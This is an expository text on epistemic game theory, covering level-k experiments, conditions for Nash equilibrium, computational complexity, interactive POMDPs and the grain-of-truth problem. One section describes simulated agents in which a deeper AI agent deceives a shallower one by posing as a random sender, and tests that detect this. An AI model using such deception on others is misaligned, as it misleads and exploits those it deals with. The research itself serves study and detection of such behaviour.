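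In the guessing game, 35 students revealed what number they expected from people who don't think strategically. The average was 57.57, significantly above 50, and only 13 students started from exactly 50. With a starting point of 57.57, level-1 and level-2 players choose 38 and 25, instead of the 33 and 22 that follow from 50. The students' starting points also varied widely. Someone who starts from 75 and picks 33 has taken two steps, but an experimenter who assumes a start of 50 would count only one. The 11 students clearly at level 0 proposed 49.82 on average, which was not significantly different from the expected 57.57.

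In the Extreme game, 31 students were clearly at level 0, but only 12 of them proposed 20, and eight proposed 19. Against such opponents, 11 earns the bonus with probability 12/31 and is worth about 18.7 on average, less than the 20 a player can get for certain. Wang and colleagues calculate that the best response is 19, and the best response to 19 is 20. The popular choices would then belong to levels 1 and 2 instead of level 9 and level 0.

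This explanation assumes that people respond to what level-0 players actually do, but the students who revealed their expectations gave 20 an average weight of 70%. With that belief, 11 has an expected payoff of 11 + 0.7 × 20 = 25, more than any other choice. Wang and colleagues also report a simpler motive, a secure payoff, which 34 of the 47 students who chose 19 or 20 mentioned.

The students' choices in the guessing game and the Extreme game were essentially uncorrelated. The levels inferred from their messages correlated more strongly, at about 0.26 for the minimum levels and 0.27 for the maximum levels. This suggests that wrong assumptions about anchors cause some of the instability in measured levels, but neither correlation is significant at the 5% level.

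### Ring games

Kneeland (2015) avoids the need for an anchor by observing how the same person chooses in two related games. *Bounded Reasoning* (Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland, 2016) gives a simpler example. Ann has three options, *a*, *b* and *c*. In the first game, *a* gives her the highest payoff whatever Bob does. The second game swaps the labels of her options so that *c* is the best. Bob has the following payoffs in both games.

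| | Ann: *a* | Ann: *b* | Ann: *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob: *x*** | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| **Bob: *y*** | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| **Bob: *z*** | 0 | 16 | 16 |

If Bob is certain that Ann is rational, he chooses *x* in the first game and *y* in the second. If he doesn't consider how her payoffs affect her choice, he has no reason to choose differently in the two games, whatever he expects her to do.

Kneeland's experiment uses a ring of four players. Player 2's payoffs depend on player 1's choice, player 3's on player 2's, player 4's on player 3's, and player 1's on player 4's. Participants play two games that differ only in player 1's payoffs. To respond to the difference, a participant in position 2 has to think about player 1's payoffs. In position 3, she has to think about how player 2 reasons about them, and in position 4 she needs one more step. Kneeland assumes that people whose reasoning stops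 before it reaches player 1 will make the same choice in both games.

Kneeland found that 93% of participants were rational, 71% were also certain that others were rational, 44% had 2-fold belief in rationality, and 22% had at least 3-fold belief. These percentages don't depend on what anyone expects from a level-0 player.

### Limited ability or doubt about others

Suppose Ann's choices show only two steps of reasoning. She may be unable to take a third step, or she may think that Bob won't take a second.

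Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta combine both explanations in a model in which reasoning has costs and benefits. Ann keeps reasoning as long as the next step seems worth the effort. If she would stop after *K* steps and expects Bob to play at level *b*, she plays at level

$$\min\{K,\; b+1\}.$$

She may therefore play at level 2 because *K* is 2 or because *b* is 1. Higher stakes can increase *K* by making further thought worthwhile, and a more sophisticated opponent can increase *b*.

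Friedenberg and colleagues cite several experiments in which people's measured levels changed with the sophistication of their opponents. They argue that these experiments don't settle whether ability limited people's levels, because people may think harder against some opponents than others.

They propose a different test, based on the distinction between reasoning and reasoning about rationality. In the two-game example, suppose Bob thinks that Ann is rational with probability 0.8 and that otherwise she picks the option that could pay her 6, her lucky number. This option is *c* in the first game and *b* in the second. Bob's best choices are then *x* in the first game and *z* in the second. These choices differ from those of someone who is certain that Ann is rational, but the change between the games shows that Bob has thought about how she decides.

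Friedenberg and colleagues applied this test to Kneeland's data. They measured how far participants reasoned about others who follow some method, rational or not. Of the participants, 12% stopped at order 1, 22% at order 2 and 28% at order 3, while 38% reached order 4 or higher. Of those who reached order 4 or higher, 54% had stopped reasoning about rationality earlier. Doubts about other people's rationality, rather than an inability to reason further, seem to have limited this 54%.

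Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, ran a new experiment and found such a gap for at least 60% of participants. These participants also earned more on average than the others. To check whether the gap came from mistakes, Friedenberg and Kneeland gave a second group games with different payoffs for player 1 that left every round of elimination unchanged. The two groups chose differently, whereas they should have chosen the same way if people had only been making random errors.

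Doubts of this kind can make a person's measured depth change from game to game. Friedenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which *R* is Bob's best choice whatever Ann does. Ann's payoffs are shown below, where *x* is less than 10.

| | Bob: *L* | Bob: *R* |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: *U*** | 10 | 0 |
| **Ann: *D*** | *x* | 10 |

Elimination removes *L* in the first round and *U* in the second. Suppose Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to choose rationally or to choose *L* by mistake. If *x* is 9, she chooses *D* and seems to have taken two steps of reasoning. If *x* is −90, she chooses *U* and seems to have taken only one, although her belief about Bob is the same.

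There is also evidence that ability matters. *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?* compares simultaneous ring games with sequential ones that require an extra step of reasoning. More than half of the level-2 and level-3 participants couldn't take the extra step, and their scores on a cognitive ability test supported this classification. Gill finds that cognitive ability and experience predict higher levels in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, though experience may also change what people expect from others.

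These findings are compatible with Friedenberg and Kneeland's. Participants pass Friedenberg and Kneeland's test if they respond sensibly to the idea that others have some method. Someone who does that can still fail to work out the additional best response needed to take the extra step in the sequential games.

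## What Nash equilibrium assumes that elimination does not

Under common belief in rationality, Ann's expectations about Bob have to make sense, but they can still be wrong. In a Nash equilibrium, each strategy is a best response to the other player's actual strategy, so players who reach one by reasoning need correct expectations. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) worked out how much players have to know to reach an equilibrium this way. They define knowing something as giving it a probability of 1.

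### Two players

If Ann and Bob are both rational and each knows what the other will choose, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. This follows directly from the definition, and neither player has to believe that the other is rational. In the game where (*u*, *l*) gives both players 3 and (*d*, *r*) gives both 1, suppose Ann chooses *d* because she is certain Bob will choose *r*, and Bob chooses *r* because he is certain Ann will choose *d*. Their choices form an equilibrium even if Ann suspects that Bob thinks *u* and *d* equally likely, which would make *r* an irrational choice for him.

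Players who choose simultaneously rarely know each other's choices. For two players, Aumann and Brandenburger therefore prove a theorem with three other premises:

1. Each player knows the other's payoffs.
2. Each player is certain that the other is rational.
3. Each player knows the other's first-order belief.

The two first-order beliefs then form a Nash equilibrium. Beliefs can do this because Ann's belief about Bob's choice is a probability distribution over his strategies, just as a randomised strategy is. In this interpretation, the probabilities in an equilibrium describe each player's uncertainty about the other, and neither player randomises.

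To prove the theorem, let $\mu$ be Ann's belief about Bob's choice and $\nu$ his belief about hers. Ann is certain that Bob is rational, and she knows his payoffs and that his belief is $\nu$. She must therefore give probability zero to any strategy that is not a best response to $\nu$, so every strategy with positive probability under $\mu$ is a best response to $\nu$. By the same argument, every strategy with positive probability under $\nu$ is a best response to $\mu$, so $\mu$ and $\nu$ form a Nash equilibrium.

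The theorem fails without the premises about rationality and payoffs. Suppose Bob is certain that Ann will choose *u* and chooses *l*, while Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to choose *l* or *r* and chooses *u*. Both are rational, and each may know what the other expects. But *r* is not a best response to *u*, so their beliefs are not in equilibrium. Ann can hold her belief if she doubts Bob's rationality, or if she thinks he may have different payoffs that make *r* attractive.

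Two players whose beliefs stop at the second order can meet all the premises. Ann needs only a first-order belief about Bob's choice and a second-order belief about how his choice relates to his expectations.

Players with higher-order beliefs can meet the conditions for Nash equilibrium without common belief in rationality. Perea (2007), in *A one-person doxastic characterization of Nash strategies*, gives an example in a coordination game. Ann chooses *u* expecting *l*, Bob chooses *l* expecting *u*, and each knows what the other expects. But Ann wrongly thinks that Bob thinks she expects *r*. She therefore thinks he considers her choice of *u* irrational, although their beliefs are in equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a misconception that common knowledge of rationality is necessary or sufficient for Nash equilibrium.

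The Out/In game shows why common belief in future rationality is not enough for equilibrium. Suppose Ann goes in and chooses *U* because she expects *L*, while Bob chooses *R* because he expects *D* after In. Both can have common belief in future rationality, but they get 0 each, and either would have done better with a different strategy. Neither knows what the other expects. If Ann had known that Bob would expect *D*, she would have expected *R* and chosen Out. If Bob had known that Ann expected *L*, he would have expected *U* and chosen *L*. The resulting strategies, (Out, *R*) in the first case and (In-*U*, *L*) in the second, are both equilibria.

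Even when the theorem's premises hold, the players' choices need not be in equilibrium. In the coordination game, suppose Ann gives *l* a probability of one quarter, Bob gives *u* a probability of one quarter, and both know this. These beliefs are an equilibrium and leave both players indifferent between their options, so Ann may choose *u* and Bob *r*, in which case both get nothing.

### Three or more players

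With a third player, Carol, two new problems arise. Bob and Carol may have different expectations about Ann, so no single strategy of hers matches both. Carol may also think Ann's and Bob's choices are correlated, whereas players in a Nash equilibrium choose independently.

For this case, Aumann and Brandenburger keep the premises about payoffs and rationality but strengthen the one about beliefs. The players' first-order beliefs must now be common knowledge, and the players must have a common prior, meaning their beliefs differ only because they have received different information. Then all players agree about what any other player will do, treat the others' choices as independent, and have beliefs that form a Nash equilibrium.

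Knowing one another's beliefs is no longer enough for equilibrium. In one of the paper's examples, Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails. Ann wins 1 if they match, Bob wins 1 if they differ, and the loser gets nothing. Carol chooses *W*, which gives her 3 if they match and 0 otherwise, or *E*, which always gives her 2. In the only equilibrium, Ann and Bob are each equally likely to choose heads or tails, so *W* would give Carol 1.5 on average and she chooses *E*.

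Now suppose there are three possible situations, and in each one all four combinations of heads and tails are equally likely. Ann and Bob know which situation they are in, but Carol sees only a signal.

| Situation | Probability | Carol's signal if Ann and Bob match | Carol's signal if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9/13 | *q* | *p* |
| 2 | 3/13 | *r* | *q* |
| 3 | 1/13 | *s* | *r* |

If Carol sees *r*, Ann and Bob either match in situation 2 or differ in situation 3. The match is three times as likely, so *W* has an expected payoff of 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 and she chooses it. If she sees *q*, she has the same belief and makes the same choice.

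Suppose the situation is 2 and Carol sees *r*. Ann and Bob know that her signal is *q* or *r*, so they know her belief and expect *W*. Carol knows that they both expect *W* and that each thinks the other equally likely to choose heads or tails. So everybody knows everybody's first-order belief, and any two players agree about what the third will do. But *W* is not a best response to independent choices by Ann and Bob, so these beliefs are not an equilibrium.

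The beliefs are not common knowledge because Ann thinks Carol may have seen *q*. If she had, Carol would consider situation 1 possible, and in situation 1 Ann and Bob would think that Carol might have seen *p* and chosen *E*. With more situations of the same kind, the players can know each other's beliefs, know that they know them, and so on to any finite order, and still not be in equilibrium.

Without a common prior, players' beliefs can also fail to form an equilibrium, even if those beliefs are common knowledge. For example, Carol might believe for no particular reason that Ann and Bob will match with probability 0.75, while they both disagree.

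If we assume that players agree about each other and treat the others' choices as independent, we don't need common knowledge, and two orders of belief are enough again. Aumann and Brandenburger mention this option but consider independence a "dubious" assumption. According to *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023), later papers by Barelli, Hellman, and Bach and Tsakas obtain the same results under somewhat weaker common-knowledge assumptions.

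### Why would the expectations be correct?

Perea objects that players who haven't communicated have no reason to be right about each other's beliefs, even if they have common belief in rationality. He uses a game from a textbook by Roger Myerson to show what assuming correct beliefs adds. The following payoffs fit his description.

| | Bob: *d* | Bob: *e* | Bob: *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: *a*** | 3, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 3 |
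| **Ann: *b*** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Ann: *c*** | 0, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |

Elimination removes nothing here, but the only equilibrium is (*b*, *e*). Ann can justify *a* by expecting Bob to choose *d*. Bob would choose *d* if he expected *c*, Ann would choose *c* if she expected *f*, and Bob would choose *f* if he expected *a*, after which the chain repeats. Every choice in the chain is rational, so Ann can choose *a* and still have common belief in rationality.

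But she expects *d* while thinking that Bob thinks she expects *f*, so she must believe that he is wrong about her. Perea shows that every justification of *a* requires her to believe this. To choose *a*, Ann must think *d* possible. Bob chooses *d* only if he thinks *c* possible, so if he considers her rational, he must think she may have a belief that makes *c* optimal. No belief makes both *a* and *c* optimal for her. If she thinks *d* and *f* equally likely, for example, *a* and *c* are worth at most 1.5, while *b* is worth more.

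Suppose that, in a two-player game, Ann believes that Bob is rational and right about her beliefs, and that he believes the same about her. Perea proves that she then chooses a strategy that is optimal in some Nash equilibrium, and that these conditions account for the gap between elimination and equilibrium. Each player need only be believed right about the other's first-order belief, so the conditions involve no beliefs above the fourth order. Perea (2025), in *Correct and Symmetric Beliefs in Standard Games*, reaches the same conclusion for players who combine common belief in rationality with what he calls a simple belief hierarchy.

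These conditions are about Ann alone, and they don't make her beliefs true. In the coordination game, she may be certain of *l* and certain that Bob knows this, while he is certain of *d* and certain that she knows that. Both meet all the conditions, but they expect different equilibria, so they play (*u*, *r*) and get nothing.

Perea defends the conditions as a reasonable shortcut. A player who knows little about how others reason may take her own beliefs as a guide to theirs. This could explain why Ann thinks Bob agrees with her, but not why he would actually agree. *Counterfactuals, Belief Changes, and Equilibrium Refinements* objects more bluntly that in a one-shot game, an intelligent player "has no ground" for believing that the others will play their part in an equilibrium, unless they have dominant strategies.

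There are several replies, which all rely on something other than the players' own reasoning about the game.

**Learning.** Players who meet repeatedly can observe each other's choices, and some plausible rules for learning from them eventually lead to equilibrium. Two players who meet only once can't learn this way, but they may belong to groups that have met many times. Aumann and Brandenburger imagine a customer buying a car. The salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she knows these statistics, so she knows what he expects of her. The salesman must also know what she expects of him, which the story doesn't explain. Aumann and Brandenburger say they don't want to make too much of the story.

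An outside mediator could publicly recommend a strategy to each player. If the recommended strategies are an equilibrium, nobody gains by being the only one to deviate. This works for players who meet only once, if they trust each other to follow the recommendation. In the Out/In game, a mediator could recommend either (In-*U*, *L*) or (Out, *R*), so the mediator's choice determines the players' expectations. If an equilibrium involves randomising, the players have no positive reason to follow the recommendation, because they are indifferent between several strategies.

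The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that history or culture could make players' expectations correct, particularly in coordination games. For example, two strangers on a narrow road both keep right because they know that everyone there does. Convention is probably the best explanation of how people who have never met could predict each other correctly, but it works only if both recognise that the convention covers their situation.

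If Ann could inspect how Bob forms his expectations, she could know his first-order belief without any shared history. People can't do this, but computer programs that read each other's code might.

The handbook chapter *Epistemic game theory* treats the results for three or more players as "negative" because they show how demanding the assumptions behind equilibrium are. It leaves open the possibility that learning or evolution could justify equilibrium. For two players, the assumptions involve only a few orders of belief, and the only difficulty is explaining where the correct beliefs come from.

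### What the two approaches predict

Every strategy that has positive probability in a Nash equilibrium survives the elimination of strictly dominated strategies. Such a strategy is a best response to the other player's equilibrium strategy, so no round of elimination can be the first to remove one. As the table shows, some strategies survive elimination but have zero probability in every Nash equilibrium.

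| One-shot game | Strategies left after elimination | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect | Both defect |
| Coordination game | All | (*u*, *l*); (*d*, *r*); *u* and *l* each with probability 1/4 |
| Guessing game, integers from 0 to 100 | 0 and 1 | Both pick 0; both pick 1; each picks 1 with probability 3/4 |
| Myerson's game | All | (*b*, *e*) |
| 11–20 game, symmetric equilibrium only | All | 15 to 20 with probabilities of 25%, 25%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% |

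If elimination leaves one strategy for each player, those strategies are the only equilibrium. In the coordination game, elimination and equilibrium allow the same strategies but not the same combinations, because players with common belief in rationality may also choose (*u*, *r*). Equilibrium rules this out by assumption, but it provides no rule for choosing between (*u*, *l*) and (*d*, *r*).

A unique equilibrium is not necessarily a good prediction either. In the symmetric equilibrium of the 11–20 game, players ask for 17, 18 or 19 with a probability of 45%, but 74% of participants in Arad and Rubinstein's experiment asked for one of those amounts.

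In games played over time, Nash equilibrium can allow strategies that backward dominance removes. In the Out/In game, (Out, *X*) is an equilibrium because Bob's choice makes no difference if Ann stays out. Game theorists usually deal with this by requiring subgame perfection, where the strategies must also be an equilibrium in every part of the game that could be a game of its own. In finite games with perfect information and no ties, subgame perfection and backward dominance both give only the backward induction solution.

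Correct expectations matter least in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. All equilibria of such a game give Ann the same expected payoff, and she can guarantee herself at least that much by playing her part in any of them, whatever Bob does. *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games* (Ismail, 2022) finds that players in these games can always know both that everyone is rational and that everyone's beliefs are correct. In games with more players, the two assumptions can contradict each other.

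### What it costs to compute them

The linear program behind Pearce's lemma tests whether a single strategy is strictly dominated. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If Ann and Bob have 100 strategies each, at most 198 rounds of elimination remove anything, and one more confirms that nothing is left to remove. Each round requires at most 200 programs, so the 199 rounds require at most 39,800.

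Linear programs can also test for weak dominance, but the order of eliminating weakly dominated strategies affects the result. In 2005, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some order removes a given strategy, even in two-player games where every payoff is 0 or 1. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and a method for one would yield methods for all. The difficulty disappears if every round removes all weakly dominated strategies at once, because then there is only one order.

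Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if players can randomise, but finding it can be hard. If we knew which strategies had positive probability in a two-player equilibrium, a linear program would find the probabilities. But with 20 strategies for each player, there are about a trillion combinations to try. Eliminating strategies first can help by making the game smaller.

Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete in games with several players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended this to two players in 2006. With three or more players, the result concerns approximate equilibria, since exact ones may involve irrational probabilities. In PPAD problems, a solution must exist because a path through an enormous network must end, but following the path may take far too long. A PPAD problem is complete if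 a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for all the others. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

This claim is about the hardest cases, and many games are much easier. In two-player zero-sum games, a linear program finds an equilibrium. But Ann can find one equilibrium without knowing which one Bob has in mind. Checking whether there are others can also be hard. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, to decide whether a two-player game has more than one equilibrium, or one that gives a player at least a certain payoff.

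All these results measure the work against the size of the table of payoffs, which can itself be enormous in a game played over time. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with *T* periods, a strategy must specify a choice for each possible sequence of the other player's earlier moves. This adds up to 2^*T* − 1 choices between two options, so each player has

$$2^{\,2^T-1}$$

strategies. For three periods this is 128, and for five it is more than two billion, although the game can end in only 1,024 ways. For ten periods the number has 308 digits.

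We can avoid listing all the strategies. With five periods, we can work back from the end through 341 small games, one for each possible history of play, and eliminate cooperation in every one. This is easy because only one outcome survives in each small game. When several survive, we have to consider their combinations in the earlier stages. For equilibrium, Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel developed a method in the 1990s that assigns probabilities to sequences of a player's own moves instead of complete strategies. If players remember what they knew and did earlier, the number of sequences grows only in proportion to the size of the game tree, and in two-player zero-sum games we can find an equilibrium by solving a linear program of about that size.

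## AI agents built to model other agents

A designer who wants an AI agent to predict other agents has to handle a regress, in which each agent has beliefs about the others' beliefs, including their beliefs about its own. The designer can cap the number of levels in advance or look for a class of agents that contains the best responses of its own members. If the agents are programs that can read each other's code, they can also simulate each other, as long as something stops the chain of simulations.

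### Interactive POMDPs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model of an agent that can't fully see the world it acts in. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state of the world, updates these probabilities after every action and observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, counting later rewards. It treats the actions of any other agents as noise with fixed probabilities.

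Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, replaced the noise with explicit models of the other agents. In their interactive POMDPs, Ann has a joint belief about the state of the world and about Bob, including what he believes, what he wants and how well he can see or hear. Let $S$ be the set of states and $M_{B,l}$ the set of models of Bob up to level $l$. Ann's beliefs are then

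$$b_{A,0}\in\Delta(S),\qquad b_{A,l}\in\Delta\big(S\times M_{B,l-1}\big)\quad\text{for } l\ge 1.$$

A level-0 agent solves an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 agent has a belief about the world and about which level-0 agent it faces, and so on. The models can also include opponents who have no beliefs and follow a fixed rule, such as choosing every action with equal probability. As in the cognitive hierarchy model, an agent can give weight to all lower levels at once. Each level number is one less than the corresponding depth of reasoning, as it is for Foxabbott and colleagues.

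### The tiger game, from the bottom up

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with two agents facing the same two doors. A tiger is behind one door and a prize behind the other. Each turn, an agent can open a door or listen. An agent gains 10 for finding the prize, loses 100 for finding the tiger and loses 1 for listening. A listener hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time. If either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side before the next turn. Listeners also hear a creak if the other agent opens a door, with 90% accuracy.

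Suppose there are three turns, Ann is at level 1, and she knows that Bob is at level 0 and starts out with no idea where the tiger is. We solve Bob's problem first. If he gives the left side a probability of *p*, opening the right door is worth

$$10p-100(1-p)=110p-100,$$

which is better than −1 only if *p* is above 0.9. So on the last turn he opens the right door if *p* is above 0.9, opens the left door if it is below 0.1, and listens otherwise. On the first two turns he listens, because one growl takes him only to 0.85 or 0.15.

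As a level-0 agent, Bob treats Ann as noise that opens each door with a probability of 0.1 per turn. After two growls from the left, he believes the tiger is behind the left door with a probability of about 0.95, allowing for the chance that it moved between growls, so he opens the right door. After two growls from the right, he opens the left door. If he has heard one growl from each side, he listens again.

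Ann also listens twice. Suppose she hears two growls from the left. She knows that nobody has opened a door, so her probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. Bob heard separate growls from the same tiger, so she makes the following forecast.

| What Bob heard | Ann's probability | What he does next |
|---|---|---|
| Left twice | 0.70 | Opens the right door |
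| One of each | 0.26 | Listens |
| Right twice | 0.04 | Opens the left door |

If Ann were at level 0, she would expect Bob to open each door with a probability of 0.1, whatever she had heard.

This forecast makes no difference to Ann on the last turn, because Bob's action doesn't affect her payoff until the tiger moves. Accordingly, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi find that a level-1 agent does no better than a level-0 agent when one turn remains, but does better with two or three. With more turns, Ann can also use creaks. If she hears one, she knows that the growls she heard before it are probably worthless, and that Bob will now listen for a while. Two new growls from the same side are then enough for her to open the other door, even if this contradicts her initial belief.

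### What nesting costs

If an agent considers *M* models at each level, solving a level-*l* problem requires solving on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs. With ten models, that is about ten POMDPs at level 1 and a thousand at level 3. Solving even one POMDP with a fixed number of turns is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. With an unlimited number of turns, no algorithm can solve every POMDP.

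In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) cut part of this computation by tracking a random sample of the possible nested beliefs instead of all of them. Their method doesn't reduce the number of plans an agent has to compare. In the tiger game, an agent hears one of two growls and one of three creak signals (left, right or silence) each turn. That makes six possible observations, so a plan for three turns must cover 1 + 6 + 36 = 43 situations. With three possible actions in each, there are 3⁴³ plans, about 3 × 10²⁰. Good algorithms avoid listing them all, but the number grows very quickly with each turn.

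### Two agents at the same level

If Ann and Bob are both at level 1, each is wrongly certain that the other is at level 0 or follows a fixed rule. This mistake can persist even if they watch each other forever. Levin and Zhang show this with a Hawk and Dove game in which two Doves get 30 each, two Hawks get nothing, and a Hawk who meets a Dove gets 70 while the Dove gets 20.

A level-0 agent that assumes the other is equally likely to choose Hawk or Dove expects 35 from Hawk and 25 from Dove, so it always chooses Hawk. Suppose Ann thinks Bob is such an agent with probability 0.9 and chooses at random with probability 0.1. She then gives a probability of 0.95 to Bob choosing Hawk, so she expects 20.5 from Dove and 3.5 from Hawk, and chooses Dove. Bob reasons in the same way and also chooses Dove, so each sees the other make a choice they had given a probability of only 0.05.

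A level-0 agent would never have chosen Dove, so Ann concludes that Bob chooses at random. Bob concludes the same about her, and from the second round on, both choose Hawk and get nothing. Neither changes their mind, because random choice can produce any run of Hawks and they have no other model left to compare it with.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi left open whether agents of this kind reach an equilibrium. *On the Difficulty of Achieving Equilibrium in Interactive POMDPs* (2006) gives a partial answer. If the agents' initial beliefs are compatible with the truth, their behaviour comes within any chosen distance of a subjective equilibrium in finite time, and reaches one in the limit. In a subjective equilibrium, each agent best-responds to its own beliefs, and its observations agree with them. Compatibility roughly requires each agent to give a nonzero probability to anything that can actually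 happen over the whole course of the game. Ann's beliefs are not compatible, because a fair coin has zero probability of producing Hawk forever. The paper also reports that compatible initial beliefs are hard to find, which makes the convergence difficult to demonstrate on a computer.

### How a deeper agent exploits a shallower one

When the levels differ, the deeper agent can predict the shallower one correctly and exploit the limits of its reasoning. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) simulated this with a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

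The receiver has a depth of reasoning of 1 and thinks the sender is one of three simple types. One type makes random offers. The other two try to keep as much as they can, but raise their offers after a rejection until they reach a limit. Against these two, the receiver rejects low offers to get better ones. Rejecting a random sender's offer achieves nothing, so the receiver accepts whatever that sender offers.

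The actual sender has a depth of 2 and can simulate all of this. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which the two selfish types would hardly ever make. Suppose the receiver starts with equal odds on the three types, and each selfish type would make this offer once in 200 games, while a random sender would make it once in 11. This one offer then raises the receiver's probability that the sender is random from one third to about 90%. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. The low offers don't reveal its type, because a random sender is as likely to make low offers as high ones. In the simulations, the receiver considered the random type the most likely for all 12 rounds, and the sender kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected.

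Alon and colleagues call a policy deceptive if it meets four conditions:

1. It is worth at least as much to the deceiver as any other policy.
2. It leads the victim to consider a false type at least as likely as the true one.
3. The false belief makes the victim choose worse than a deeper agent would in its place.
4. The deceiver's depth is greater than the victim's.

They also apply this definition to the receiver's habit of rejecting offers in order to get more from a selfish sender, even though that sender has no beliefs about the receiver that could be false.

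They also say that an agent can't model an opponent of its own depth or greater without violating logical principles of self-reference. Kets's example with four vague types shows that this claim is too strong for opponents of equal depth. An interactive POMDP excludes such opponents because it builds each level of models entirely from the levels below.

### What the shallower agent can detect

The receiver can notice that none of its models fits, even though it can't work out what the sender is doing. Alon and colleagues add two tests for this. For each sender type it considers possible, the receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers. It compresses the real sequence with gzip, a file-compression program, and checks whether it shrinks about as much as the simulated ones. A sequence that repeats the same low offer shrinks too much to be random. The receiver also checks whether its total earnings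 fall within the simulated range.

Once a type fails either test, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. If no type is left, the receiver rejects every further offer, which reduces both players' earnings. The deeper sender can predict this too, so the threat limits how much it takes. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the tests reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The sender still posed as random, but it varied its offers enough to pass the tests for longer.

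No test setting was best against all the senders. Strict settings often flagged a sender who really was random, and the receiver then turned down money for no reason. The more demanding of the two deceptive senders cooperated only when the settings were lax.

A similar test would help Ann in the Hawk and Dove game, since a fair coin produces ten Hawks in a row about once in a thousand tries. But in the ultimatum game, the receiver knows every simple type that might exist, and the sender knows exactly how the receiver thinks. Outside a simulation, both would have to learn these things, and the receiver could easily mistake an unfamiliar honest opponent for a deceiver. Even so, Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, cite the risk of exploitation as one reason to measure language models' depth of reasoning.

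### The grain-of-truth problem

Ann got stuck because she gave no probability to what Bob was really doing. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players avoid such failures if each gives positive prior probability to the other's actual strategy, a requirement they called a grain of truth. Suppose two players meet this requirement and repeat a game forever, each maximising expected reward given their beliefs about the other's strategy. *fixed points in mortal population games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, summarises the result as saying that they learn to predict each other and their strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium. Learning therefore gives the players the correct expectations that Nash equilibrium assumes.

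The main idea behind the learning part is a short calculation. Let *w* be Ann's prior probability for Bob's true strategy $\mu$, and let $\xi$ be her overall prediction, which averages over all the strategies she considers possible. For any sequence of moves *x*,

$$\xi(x)\ge w\,\mu(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad -\log_2\xi(x)\le-\log_2\mu(x)+\log_2\frac1w.$$

The left-hand side of the second inequality measures Ann's total surprise. It can exceed the total surprise of somebody who knew Bob's strategy from the start by at most a fixed amount. If *w* is one in a thousand, that amount is about 10 bits over the endless game, the same as the surprise from ten fair coin tosses. Ann's predictions must therefore become nearly as good as that person's.

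It is surprisingly hard to give two players a grain of truth about each other. Suppose Ann and Bob repeatedly choose heads or tails, and Ann wins if they match while Bob wins if they differ. Each thinks the other always chooses heads or always chooses tails. After the first round, Ann's best response is to copy Bob's last move, and Bob's is to do the opposite of Ann's. Neither player had considered the other's strategy possible, so in the second round one of them always sees a move they had thought impossible.

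If we add both strategies to the lists, each player considers four strategies possible and needs another new strategy that can tell all four apart and respond to each. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that this problem arises in many repeated games. If the strategies that players can learn to predict are varied enough, they don't include the players' own best responses.

Even an extremely large class can have this defect. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, gives positive probability to every environment that a computer program could generate. However, as *attacking the grain of truth problem using bayes savage* points out, AIXI itself is uncomputable. An environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore outside the first one's prior. When MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a solution, only small classes were known to have a grain of truth. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence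 Research Institute, which studies the theory of AI alignment.)

### Reflective oracles

The solution appears in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein. Its class of agents consists of programs that can toss coins and consult a reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer alone. Here, the questions have the form "does program *T* output 1 with a probability above *p*?", and *T* may consult the same oracle. For a program that always outputs 0 or 1, the rule is

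$$O(T,p)=\begin{cases}\text{yes} & \text{if } \Pr(T\text{ outputs }1)>p,\\ \text{no} & \text{if } \Pr(T\text{ outputs }1)<p,\\ \text{either, possibly at random} & \text{if they are equal.}\end{cases}$$

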